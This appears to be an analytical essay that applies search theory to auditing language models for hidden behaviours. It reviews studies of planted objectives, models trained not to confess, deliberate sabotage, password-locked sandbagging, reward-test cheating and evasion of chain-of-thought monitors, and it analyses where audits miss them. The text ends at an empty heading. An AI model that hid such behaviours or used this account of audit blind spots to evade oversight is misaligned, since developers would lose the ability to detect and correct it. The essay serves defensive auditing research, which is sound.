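Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, in four ways. They trained the model either on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents describing it. When asked, many of the resulting models gave answers that acknowledged the planted behaviour. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported such answers on about 9% of test prompts after training on transcripts and 51% after training on documents.

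Every model was then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate answers with the confession removed. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalises the original answers, which include the confession, and it led to fewer confessions than supervised fine-tuning.

The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, and another language model judges whether any of the agent's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran 16 investigations per model with each set, so each percentage in the table is based on 896 investigations.

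| Tool added to plain chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, it continues a piece of raw text with no chat format. Neither method helped when the agent had to write each input itself. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs per call, runs them and returns the results.

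This comparison does not hold effort constant. The limit of 25,000 tokens per investigation covers only what the agent writes, so a call that sends 100 prompts to the model uses hardly any of it. Some of the gain from scaffolding may come from querying the model more. The agents rarely made those extra queries on their own, and in two thirds of the investigations that offered ordinary text completion, they never used it.

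The benchmark also does not penalise wrong guesses. Someone who had read the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them without sending a prompt and include the right one 71% of the time, which is more often than any tool in the table. The benchmark reports no false-alarm rate, so a developer who gets ten guesses about a new model cannot tell from these trials how likely it is that any of them is true.

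### Differences between behaviours

The average of 35.5% covers behaviours that the agent nearly always found and others that it nearly always missed. Models that flatter users, promote themselves or try to form an emotional bond do so in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found these behaviours through plain chat. The agent also identified strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but deference to mistaken users in only 17.

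Access to Petri's transcripts changed which behaviours the agent found. With the transcripts, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, but concern for animals in only 37. Two methods with similar average success rates can therefore cover different cells.

Tools that read the model's activations made the largest difference for a behaviour called Anti-AI Regulation, in which the model is sceptical of AI rules when a user mentions specific legislation. The figures below are for the version trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess.

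| Tool | Successful investigations out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The sparse autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, even though the prompts were generic. The agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. This is good evidence that reading activations can point an auditor to the right cell. It is weaker evidence about the success rate on a new target, because this model was one of the 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed and tuned their tools.

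A model with the planted behaviour Contextual Optimism gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Using scaffolded user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 of the model trained on transcripts. Both models had been fine-tuned not to confess. When the model wrote the user's part, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. No tool that reads or changes activations helped with this behaviour.

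### Differences between ways of planting

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success rate about as much as which tool the agent had. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess, and 22.2% on the hardest group, models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On that group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

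Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest group of models, where the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, against 40.2% for plain chat. On models trained on transcripts and fine-tuned not to confess, success was about 34% with or without the tools. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on transcripts. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce such text when it writes without a chat format, so the tool partly detects how the behaviour was planted, much as a searcher in a field trial might find a manikin by following the footprints of the person who placed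 it.

One such footprint came from a mistake in the training data. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked the transcripts of their first round of trials, they found that many models trained with KTO continued past the end of their replies and invented the user's next message. On average, 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Invented user messages had revealed Contextual Optimism, so the fault could have provided clues in ordinary chat. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments.

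Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, while an unplanned behaviour might emerge more diffusely. But a model with an unplanned behaviour may not have been trained against confessing it, and such training made the planted behaviours harder to find. The trials cannot show which effect is larger. The gap between 51.3% and 22.2% illustrates how much the success rate can change when only the training method differs.

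### From evidence to a correct guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on a fixed set of inputs and had language models judge whether the output was enough to identify the behaviour, or at least pointed clearly towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

If a tool produces useful evidence for 80% of the behaviours, and an agent turns that evidence into a correct guess half the time, the audit finds 40% of the behaviours through that tool. A test of the tool alone would overstate the probability of detection by a factor of two. The land trials of sweep width avoided this problem by sending real searchers down the track.

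Agents underused good tools or used them badly. When they could prefill the model's replies, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. A tool can also replace better searching. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with plain chat, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty led many models to report faults they did not have, so the agent spent time on false leads.

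Agents sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even when the evidence was clear. One model was planted with a tendency to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

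Checking a known hypothesis is much easier than discovering an unknown behaviour. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A second agent, given no description, found seven of ten behaviours. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read, so the search effort includes the reader's time.

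### Trials with human auditors

Anthropic gave the model that exploits errors in reward models to four teams of researchers who did not know its objective, and three teams found the objective. All four teams searched the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often teams would succeed on other targets.

Detection rates can differ greatly between models with the same planted objective. In the original auditing-game model, user sampling revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, while asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed it in 11.4%. If samples are independent, an auditor would need about 250 user samples or 25 continuations for a 95% chance of seeing this information at least once. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama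 3.3 70B and trained the model to hide it. With 100 samples of each kind, both rates fell to nearly zero.

An auditor who applied the 11.4% rate to the new model would calculate a less than 1 in 100,000 chance that 100 samples would miss the objective. The replication did find a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of the errors. Nobody has tested whether an auditor who did not know the objective would have understood the feature.

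In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested their own pre-release procedure (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who did not know which model was which then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five correctly.

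The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage of the other two, but this evidence was lost when the agent summarised thousands of conversations. If 1% of conversations contain sabotage and score 9 for bad behaviour, while the rest average 3, the overall average rises only to 3.06. Anyone who reads the highest-scoring conversations, roughly as the researcher did, will still see the sabotage at once. One real detection is enough for a search, so an auditor has to keep the extreme scores.

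The trial was easier than a real audit could be because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, and because the sabotage spread to programming tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. It was harder in one respect, because the benign versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. If the comparison had been with a released model, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

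*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which a blue team tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing their true capabilities. A red team had trained some models to do badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. It had also prepared benign models with distracting habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives.

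After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes to activations, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. The team then had a further 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

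Training on one correct example of a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved benign models too, so a rise in performance was an ambiguous sign of sandbagging. Including benign models made this trial much more informative, because counting only the sandbaggers found would have shown the blue team improving from one of two to two of two. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models (plus five from an easier practice round) and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

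### How success grows with effort

AuditBench measures success after one investigation of fixed length, which gives a single point on the detection function. If the same exponential formula held for every behaviour, a second independent investigation by plain chat would raise success from 35.5% to 58.4%. The best scaffolded tool would then succeed no more often than two plain-chat investigations.

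Scaffolded text completion is worth considerably more than one repetition of plain chat, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. If plain chat finds each of the three most obvious behaviours in 95% of investigations, and finds animal welfare and deference to users at their measured rates, the other nine must average about 10% to give 35.5% overall. A second investigation would mostly find the easy behaviours again, so success would rise to 44% at most, and to less if some of the nine are harder to find than others.

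Anthropic built an agent that uses chat, training data and interpretability tools to search for the objective of its reward-model exploiter. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, success rose to 42%. Four independent investigations would succeed about as often, 43% of the time, if one success among them were always enough. But the combining agent also has to recognise which finding is right, so each extra investigation adds less than this calculation implies. Both percentages may be too high because Anthropic used the same model to develop the agent.

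*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measured the effect of pooling at several false-alarm rates. Its agents inspect the training data and question the model to judge whether someone has fine-tuned it to be harmful. The table gives the share of attacks they detected.

| False alarms allowed | One investigation | Pooled investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
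| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

Pooling adds 44 percentage points to the detection rate when no false alarms are allowed, and 15 points when a 5% false-alarm rate is allowed. To avoid every false alarm, the threshold must be above the highest score of any benign model, and one erratic investigation can raise that score. Combining several investigations makes the scores less variable, which explains why pooling helps most at the strictest threshold. Pooling appears to help less with attacks that the agents tend to overlook, since 44% of them escaped the pooled investigations even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

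These results are consistent with the loss of evidence in the saboteur trial. Pooling repeated judgements of the same model reduces the chance variation between them, but averaging over thousands of conversations hides sabotage that occurs in only a few.

Allowing an agent more turns does not help if it leaves them unused. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent had up to 15 turns to question models with planted biases about race, gender or age, and instructions encouraged it to use most or all of them. With plain questioning it used 3.4 on average, and no investigation used all 15. It used the most turns on the age bias, which it was worst at identifying, and the fewest on the race bias, which it was best at identifying. Plotting success against turns used would therefore give the misleading impression that searching longer makes an auditor less likely to succeed. To measure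 a detection function, the organisers have to set the amount of effort themselves.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in a simpler setting. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent saw each model's decisions on a few random cases and had to predict the rest. When prompted, some models gave a true explanation of their rule and some gave a false one, while others were not trained to explain themselves.

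With ten cases and no training in explanation, the agent predicted 75.0% of decisions correctly. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve accuracy. Asking the model to explain itself raised accuracy to 81.8%, more than any tool did, if its explanations were truthful, but false explanations lowered accuracy to 73.1%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a trial has to control what a model will reveal when asked, because otherwise researchers may credit a tool with evidence that came from the questioning.

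When the trial was repeated with 3, 5, 20 and 50 cases, every method improved with more cases and their ranking stayed the same. For models that gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching added about ten percentage points with three cases and about four with ten, and the gap kept narrowing as cases were added. In this setting, a tool that reads the model's internals reduces the number of queries an auditor needs, so it is most useful when the auditor can make only a few.

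The random-search law helps explain why rules with more conditions were harder. A rule that uses four facts has 16 branches, and if the branches are about equally common, ten random cases reach fewer than eight on average. Accuracy on these rules was 57% without tools. Fifty cases would reach about 15 branches. An agent that could choose its cases might cover all 16 with far fewer than fifty, but Zhong and colleagues did not let their agents choose.

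## Splitting an audit budget across layers, components and methods

An auditor usually has several methods to choose from, and a method that works well in one cell may fail in another. The plan therefore needs a detection rate α_ij for each method j in each cell i, along with the amount of the budget c_j that one unit of method j uses. How to use these numbers depends on whether the auditor can aim the method. An auditor can point a probe at a particular layer, but a conversation runs through the whole network, and the auditor can't choose which hidden behaviour it will reveal.

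### Methods aimed at one cell

Suppose an auditor buys n_ij units of each method j in cell i. If the methods miss independently, they all miss a target in that cell with probability exp(−Σ_j α_ij n_ij). Each unit of money spent on method j adds α_ij/c_j to the sum, however much the auditor has already spent. So all the money for a cell should go to the method with the highest ratio α_ij/c_j, denoted r_i. The single-method formula then allocates (1/r_i) ln(p_i r_i/λ) to cell i, or nothing if that is negative.

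In an example with invented numbers, an auditor can search the early, middle and late layers of a network with probes, which take one hour per unit, or with an activation-reading model, which takes three hours per unit.

| Layers | Prior mass | Probe, rate per unit | Reader, rate per unit | Probe, rate per hour | Reader, rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
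| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A unit of reading is better than a unit of probing in every layer, but an hour of reading is better than an hour of probing only in the middle layers. With ten hours, the best plan is to spend 2.5 probing the early layers, 4.3 reading the middle ones and 3.2 probing the late ones, which finds the target with probability 80.8%. With the best division of hours, an auditor who used only reading would reach 74.0%, and one who used only probing would reach 73.2%. The exact division matters less here than the choice of method, since dividing the ten hours equally and using the right method in each layer still gives 79.6%.

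The plan changes if the auditor can use only whole readings and whole hours of probing. The best plan is then one reading and one hour of probing in the middle layers, and three hours of probing in each of the other two groups of layers, which gives a detection probability of 79.0%. It uses both methods in the middle layers because a second reading there would leave too few hours for the other groups.

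Published trials can't fill in a table like this one. AuditBench applied each tool that reads or changes activations at one fixed layer, so its results can't show whether another layer would have been better. It used layer 40 for activation oracles and steering, and layer 50 for sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Finer cells make the problem worse because each new cell needs a rate for every method. Treating the attention and MLP parts of each layer separately, for example, doubles the number of cells. An auditor who can't measure that many rates is better off with a few large cells.

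### Methods that search every cell at once

If a run of method j has some chance of finding a target in any cell, the auditor chooses only how many runs n_j of each method to make. The aim is to minimise the miss probability

m = Σ_i p_i exp(−Σ_j α_ij n_j), subject to Σ_j c_j n_j ≤ K.

Spending on method j lowers m at the rate Σ_i p_i α_ij exp(−Σ_k α_ik n_k)/c_j per unit of money, where k runs over all the methods. In the best plan, every method in use has the same marginal return λ, and no unused method has a higher one. As searches with a method fail, the remaining probability concentrates in the cells where that method works badly, so its return falls and another method may then have a higher one. The auditor never needs more methods than cells, because with more, the auditor can always drop one and search every cell at least as thoroughly for the same money.

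In AuditBench, the cells are kinds of behaviour. With plain chat, the agent found concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations and deference to users in 17 of 64, so a single run misses them with probabilities of 6% and 73%. With Petri's summaries, it found the same behaviours in 37 and 41 of 64 investigations, so a single run misses them with probabilities of 42% and 36%.

Suppose a model has one of these two behaviours, each equally likely, and the auditor's budget covers four runs, each using an equal share. If runs are independent, four chat runs miss the target with probability ½(0.0625⁴ + 0.734⁴) = 14.5%, and nearly all of these misses occur when the target is deference to users. Four Petri runs miss it with probability 2.4%. The best split is one chat run and three Petri runs, which miss it with probability 1.9%, because a single chat run has only a 6.25% chance of missing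 the animal welfare behaviour.

### Why these miss probabilities are too low

Each count of 64 combines 16 investigations of each of four models. Multiplying the miss probabilities assumes that all models with a given behaviour are equally hard to audit, which is unlikely because their training methods differ. In the worst case consistent with the totals, the agent would always succeed on some models and always fail on others, and it would fail on the same models with both tools.

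The investigations that used Petri also share their evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri three times on each of its 106 seed instructions, which gave about 318 conversations per model. They saved the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour, and every investigation of that model had access to the same 50 summaries. If none of them reveals the behaviour, a second agent will find nothing new by reading them. It may still find the behaviour by questioning the model, so the investigations are only partly dependent.

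The table shows how much each assumption matters. The middle column is for the case where Petri runs after the first add nothing. The last column is for the case where success is as uneven across models as the totals allow.

| Four runs | Independent runs | Petri repeats add nothing | Most uneven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chat | 14.5% | 14.5% | 34.7% |
| 3 chat, 1 Petri | 7.1% | 7.1% | 18.2% |
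| 2 chat, 2 Petri | 3.5% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 1 chat, 3 Petri | 1.9% | 14.5% | 16.7% |
| 4 Petri | 2.4% | 39.1% | 28.3% |

Some mixture beats either tool alone in all three columns, so the case for using both is fairly robust. The best proportions vary across the columns, as does the miss probability, which ranges from 1.9% to 16.7% for the apparently best plan. To get better figures, an auditor could start from the results for individual models, which Sheshadri and colleagues also chart, and would need a fresh set of Petri conversations for each run.

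Assuming that every run takes the same effort is another simplification. The 318 conversations, of up to 15 turns each, take a lot of effort before the first investigation with Petri, but reading the summaries afterwards takes little. These two behaviours also favour mixing the tools, since Sheshadri and colleagues chose them to show that the tools find different things.

### What justifies a mix of methods

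The chat-and-Petri result depends on each tool having the higher rate for one of the behaviours. If one method had the higher rate per unit of budget for every kind of target, the auditor should use only that method. Sheshadri and colleagues found steering towards honesty "harmful across the board", so it should not get a share of the budget merely because it is a different kind of tool.

Other trials give weaker evidence of different blind spots. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes language models that look for errors in benchmarks for AI agents. The best single model found 54.2% of 24 known issues, while five models together found 83.3%, and each found some that the others missed. But five audits should find more issues than one audit does, even if all the auditors have the same strengths. Five independent runs of the best model would find 98% of the issues if all were equally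 hard, and fewer if it could never find some of them. Only a comparison of five different models with five runs of the best one would show how much variety helps. The five audits covered 50 tasks for under $15, so at that price an auditor has little need to choose.

Anthropic's trial with three models trained to sabotage its work gives a clearer example. Treutlein and colleagues later described evidence that the auditor hadn't found. When given "The next time I'm deployed" to continue as plain text, one model described a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The auditor had already classified this model correctly from other evidence. With a better-hidden saboteur, one such continuation takes almost no effort and might be worth more than another hundred ordinary conversations.

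Giving an agent more tools can make it do worse. The agents with Petri's summaries could still chat with the model, but they found concern for animals much less often than agents that could only chat. The calculation above avoids this loss because it assumes that the auditor runs the methods separately and pools the guesses.

Separate budgets also justify mixing methods, even in a single cell. Suppose an auditor has 40 hours of computing and 12 hours of analysts' time, and can't exchange one for the other. An automated run takes 4 hours of computing and half an hour of an analyst's time, and has a detection rate of 0.2. A manual session takes 2 hours of each and has a rate of 0.4. If the auditor uses only automated runs, there is enough computing for ten, which miss the target with probability exp(−2) = 13.5%. If the auditor uses only manual sessions, there is enough analysts' time for six,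 which miss it with probability 9.1%. Eight automated runs and four manual sessions use up both budgets and miss it with probability 4.1%. If the auditor could sell spare computing time to hire analysts, there would be one budget again and a single best method.

Some methods are useless without each other, so their detection rates can't be added as if the methods were substitutes. In the saboteur trial, the automated agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs, while a person who read some of the agent's conversations identified all three within the two hours allowed. That person would have had nothing to read if the agent hadn't run. When one method produces evidence and another recognises it, their chances of success multiply. Suppose each stage succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−x) after x units of effort. Four units divided equally then give a detection probability of 0.865²,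 or 75%, while four units on either stage alone give zero.

Some methods can't find certain targets, however often the auditor runs them. Suppose one method can find only 60% of the targets in a cell, but finds those at a rate of 1 per unit of effort. Another can find all of them, at a rate of 0.4, and a unit of effort uses the same share of the budget with either method. The auditor should start with the fast method and switch permanently to the slow one after 0.81 units. With a budget of three units, this plan misses the target 28% of the time, compared with 43% for the fast method alone and 30% for the slow one alone.

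Uncertainty about detection rates can also be a reason to divide effort between methods. If an auditor knows that two methods each have a detection rate of 1, four units of effort miss the target with probability exp(−4) = 1.8%, however they are divided. If each rate is instead unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, four units of one method miss with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, but two units of each miss with probability (1/3)² = 11%. This gain requires the two rates to be independent. If both depend on the same unknown, such as whether the model represents its objective in a readable way, they will be high or low together, and dividing the effort gains nothing.

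OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, the company thinks the three together give more convincing evidence than any one alone. That is plausible, since tests for known risks can't cover unknown ones, but it doesn't settle how to divide an audit budget among them. A method's failure to find a problem isn't automatically a reason to switch to another. If the search has a single cell and the detection rates are known, the method that was best before the failure is still best afterwards.

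### Choosing the next run

Finding the best combination of whole runs can require comparing many plans. A simpler procedure, greedy choice, always adds the run that most raises the probability of detection. In the chat-and-Petri example with independent runs, it adds a Petri run, then a chat run, then two more Petri runs, which is the best plan for four runs.

Greedy choice isn't always best when methods cover several cells. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in either of two cells. Two specialised methods each cover a different cell, where they always find the target if it is there, while a general method finds it in either cell with probability 0.6. A greedy auditor with two runs would start with the general method, because a specialised method has only a 0.5 chance of success. The best second choice is then to repeat the general method, which gives an 84% chance of finding the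 target over both runs, whereas running the two specialised methods would have found it for certain.

Diminishing returns limit how far greedy choice can fall short of the best plan. Suppose every run uses the same amount of the budget, and the best plan of N runs has detection probability P*. At any stage, adding all N of that plan's runs to those already made would raise the detection probability to at least P*. Each of them adds at least as much now as it would after some of the others, so at least one must close 1/N or more of the gap between the current probability and P*. The greedy choice is the run that adds most, so it closes at least as much. After N greedy choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/N)^N times P*, which is less than P*/e. Greedy choice therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible detection probability, and at least 68% when N is four.

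If runs have different costs, choosing by gain per unit of cost loses this guarantee, because a cheap run can use up money needed for a much better one. Choosing either the greedy plan or the single best affordable run, whichever has the higher estimated detection probability, guarantees about 32% of the optimum. No such guarantee holds when a useful run requires preparation that finds nothing by itself. Like the optimal plans, the guarantee is based on the auditor's estimate of the detection probability, so it may not hold for the true probability if the estimated rates are wrong.

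### Improving a method before using it

An auditor can also use part of the budget to improve the tools. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, studied a searcher who divides a fixed time between searching and raising detection rates. If G_i is the time used to improve the rate in cell i, that rate becomes α_i(G_i), and the probability of missing the target is Σ p_i exp(−α_i(G_i) x_i).

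Nakai proved that in some optimal plan, all the improving comes before all the searching. If a searcher moves a little improvement ahead of a little searching, the total time on each stays the same, but the search benefits from the higher rate sooner. An optimal plan also never includes improving the rate in a cell that won't be searched. A research group can easily break this rule by spending months refining a tool for a layer that it then has no time to audit.

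For a single cell, the searcher maximises α(G)(K − G), the final rate times the time left for searching. When improvement has steady or diminishing returns, Nakai's solution is to search at once if K is at most α(0)/α′(0), where α′ is the speed at which improvement raises the rate. This ratio is the time needed to double the rate at its initial speed of improvement. If the rate rises steadily, the searcher should spend half of any time beyond this threshold on improvement.

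Suppose a method has a rate of 0.5 per week, and each week spent improving it adds 0.25, so doubling the rate takes two weeks. An auditor with two weeks should start searching immediately. With six weeks, the auditor should improve the method for two and then search for four, which lowers the miss probability to 1.8%, from 5.0% if all six weeks went to searching.

With several cells, slowly improving the method in one uses budget that could go to searching another. Nakai's example has two equally probable cells with initial rates of 1 and 2, where a unit of improvement adds 3 to the rate in the first cell and 2 in the second. With a budget of 3, his conditions give a plan that spends 0.66 units on improvement in the first cell, 0.17 on improvement in the second, and the rest on searching. This raises the detection probability to 94.2%, from 87.2% when the whole budget goes to searching. Most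 of the improvement goes to the cell where the method starts out worse, because it improves faster there. More than one plan can satisfy the conditions, so a planner has to compare the candidates.

Many improvements to audit tools come in a single step. Spending s of a budget K to raise the detection rate from α to α′ is worthwhile if α′(K − s) > αK, so doubling the rate is worth up to half the budget. On AuditBench's models trained on documents, for example, agents that wrote their own text-completion inputs found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably. Across all models, scaffolding raised the success rate from about 35% to 58%, which would mean twice the detection rate if every target were equally hard. Part of that gain may reflect extra prompts, but the scaffold is a short program that auditors can reuse, so it would be worth building even for a small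 audit.

Work on a tool can also fail to improve the audit. Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools by having a language model judge samples of the tools' output. They tried eleven thresholds for discarding incoherent features from the sparse autoencoder, and fifteen thresholds of another kind for the logit lens. Neither tool helped the agent much on any type of model. In Nakai's terms, their improvement effort went into the judged quality of the output rather than the detection rate.

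Measuring a method's detection rate is useful only if the result could change the plan. Suppose an auditor has four units of effort and a method with a known rate of 0.5, while a new method is equally likely to have a rate of 1 or 0.1. The new method has the higher average rate, but spending all four units on it would miss the target 34% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the known method. A trial on planted behaviours that revealed the new method's exact rate would let the auditor pick the better one. If the trial used half a unit of that budget, the miss probability would fall to 10.2%, but if it used a whole unit, the benefit would disappear. If the new method's possible rates were 0.4 and 0.1, the auditor would use the known method whatever the result.

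Detection rates can also fall from one model to the next. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The company concluded that developing auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought was important. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's later finding that the next version was even better at evading these monitors in some tests. A plan based on the old detection rate would give chain-of-thought monitoring too much of the budget.

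### What developers disclose about effort

An outsider checking a developer's allocation would look first at the system card, the document a developer publishes to describe its tests of a new model. To reconstruct the allocation, they would need to know how much the developer used each method, how much effort that took in a common unit, and which kinds of target the method covered. To judge whether the allocation was good, they would also need detection rates.

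Anthropic's cards divide the behavioural evidence into reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and an automated behavioural audit. Counts are available for some of these methods. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, reports that the audit consists of 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's system card describes a simulated deployment over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

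These counts don't convert into one another. A session in which an agent questions a model over dozens of turns may take far more or far less computing than a single coding task, and neither count includes the hours people spent reading the results. In a 2025 assessment of its own and OpenAI's models, Anthropic called the automated auditing agent the most labour-intensive part of the work. That ranks the methods by staff time but doesn't show whether the agent took 40% or 90% of the hours.

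The published figures give more detail on how developers divide effort within one method. The 2,300 sessions average two per scenario. Treutlein and colleagues used the same settings as a real pre-release audit and ran about 2,100 conversations on 700 seed instructions, or three each. Suppose one scenario in a thousand can bring out a hidden behaviour, and does so in half of its conversations. Then an audit with 700 scenarios and three conversations on each has a 46% chance of finding the behaviour, and one with 1,150 scenarios and two conversations on each has a 58% chance. Running 2,300 different scenarios once each would raise this to 68%. But repeating a scenario takes only computing, while somebody has to write each new one, so the best balance depends on whether computing or writing time is scarcer.

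System cards also report results that are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into the audit. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. This result can be compared with those of earlier models if the audits were equally thorough, but it doesn't give the probability that the audit would have missed a hidden objective. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI similarly cautions that the results of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources.

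Outside assessors may disclose more. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from within the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's plan for a team of six to work there for four months, or 24 person-months. Apollo has promised to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. A list of those questions would identify cells that received no effort, which a count of sessions can't do.

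## How fast confidence in absence can grow

An audit that finds nothing should make a developer more confident that a model has no hidden objective. The increase in confidence depends on the prior probability π that a target exists and the probability m that the whole search would miss an existing target.

A search can end without a detection in two ways. Either there is no target, which has probability 1 − π, or there is one and the search missed it, which has probability πm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a target exists after a failed search is

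πm/(1 − π + πm).

The result is simpler in odds, the probability that a target exists divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the search = m × π/(1 − π).

A failed search multiplies the odds of presence by its miss probability, m. In the example with cells A and B, the two failed looks together had m = 0.5, so they reduced even odds to one to two, or a probability of one third. The miss probabilities of several audits can be multiplied together if the audits miss independently. Otherwise, the m for each later audit has to be the probability that it misses a target that the earlier ones missed.

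### Coverage and confidence under random search

Under the random-search law, m = exp(−C), so

ln(odds after) = ln(π/(1 − π)) − C.

The natural logarithm of the odds falls by one for each unit of coverage, so dividing the odds by ten always takes ln 10, or about 2.3, units. The table starts from π = 0.1.

| Coverage C | Miss probability | Probability that a target exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
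| 1 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.075% |

For someone who starts from π = 0.1, lowering the probability that the target is present to 1% takes a coverage of 2.4, lowering it to 0.1% takes 4.7, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 7.0. For someone who starts from π = 0.5, the figures are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2. The difference is 2.2 each time, so a disagreement about the prior changes the coverage needed by a fixed amount, however strict the standard.

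Suppose a hidden behaviour shows up in response to one in a thousand independent prompts, and the auditor always recognises it. Lowering the probability that the model has the behaviour from 10% to 1% then requires 2,400 prompts that don't trigger it, and lowering it from 10% to 0.01% requires 7,000. Srivastava (2026) derives the same law in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, where an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to detect, with probability 1 − η, a behaviour that appears in a fraction ε of test inputs. If the behaviour appears once in a million prompts, going from 10% to 1% requires 2.4 million prompts. If the model does have the behaviour, a product that answers a hundred million similar prompts would show it about a hundred times.

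### The rate under an optimal plan

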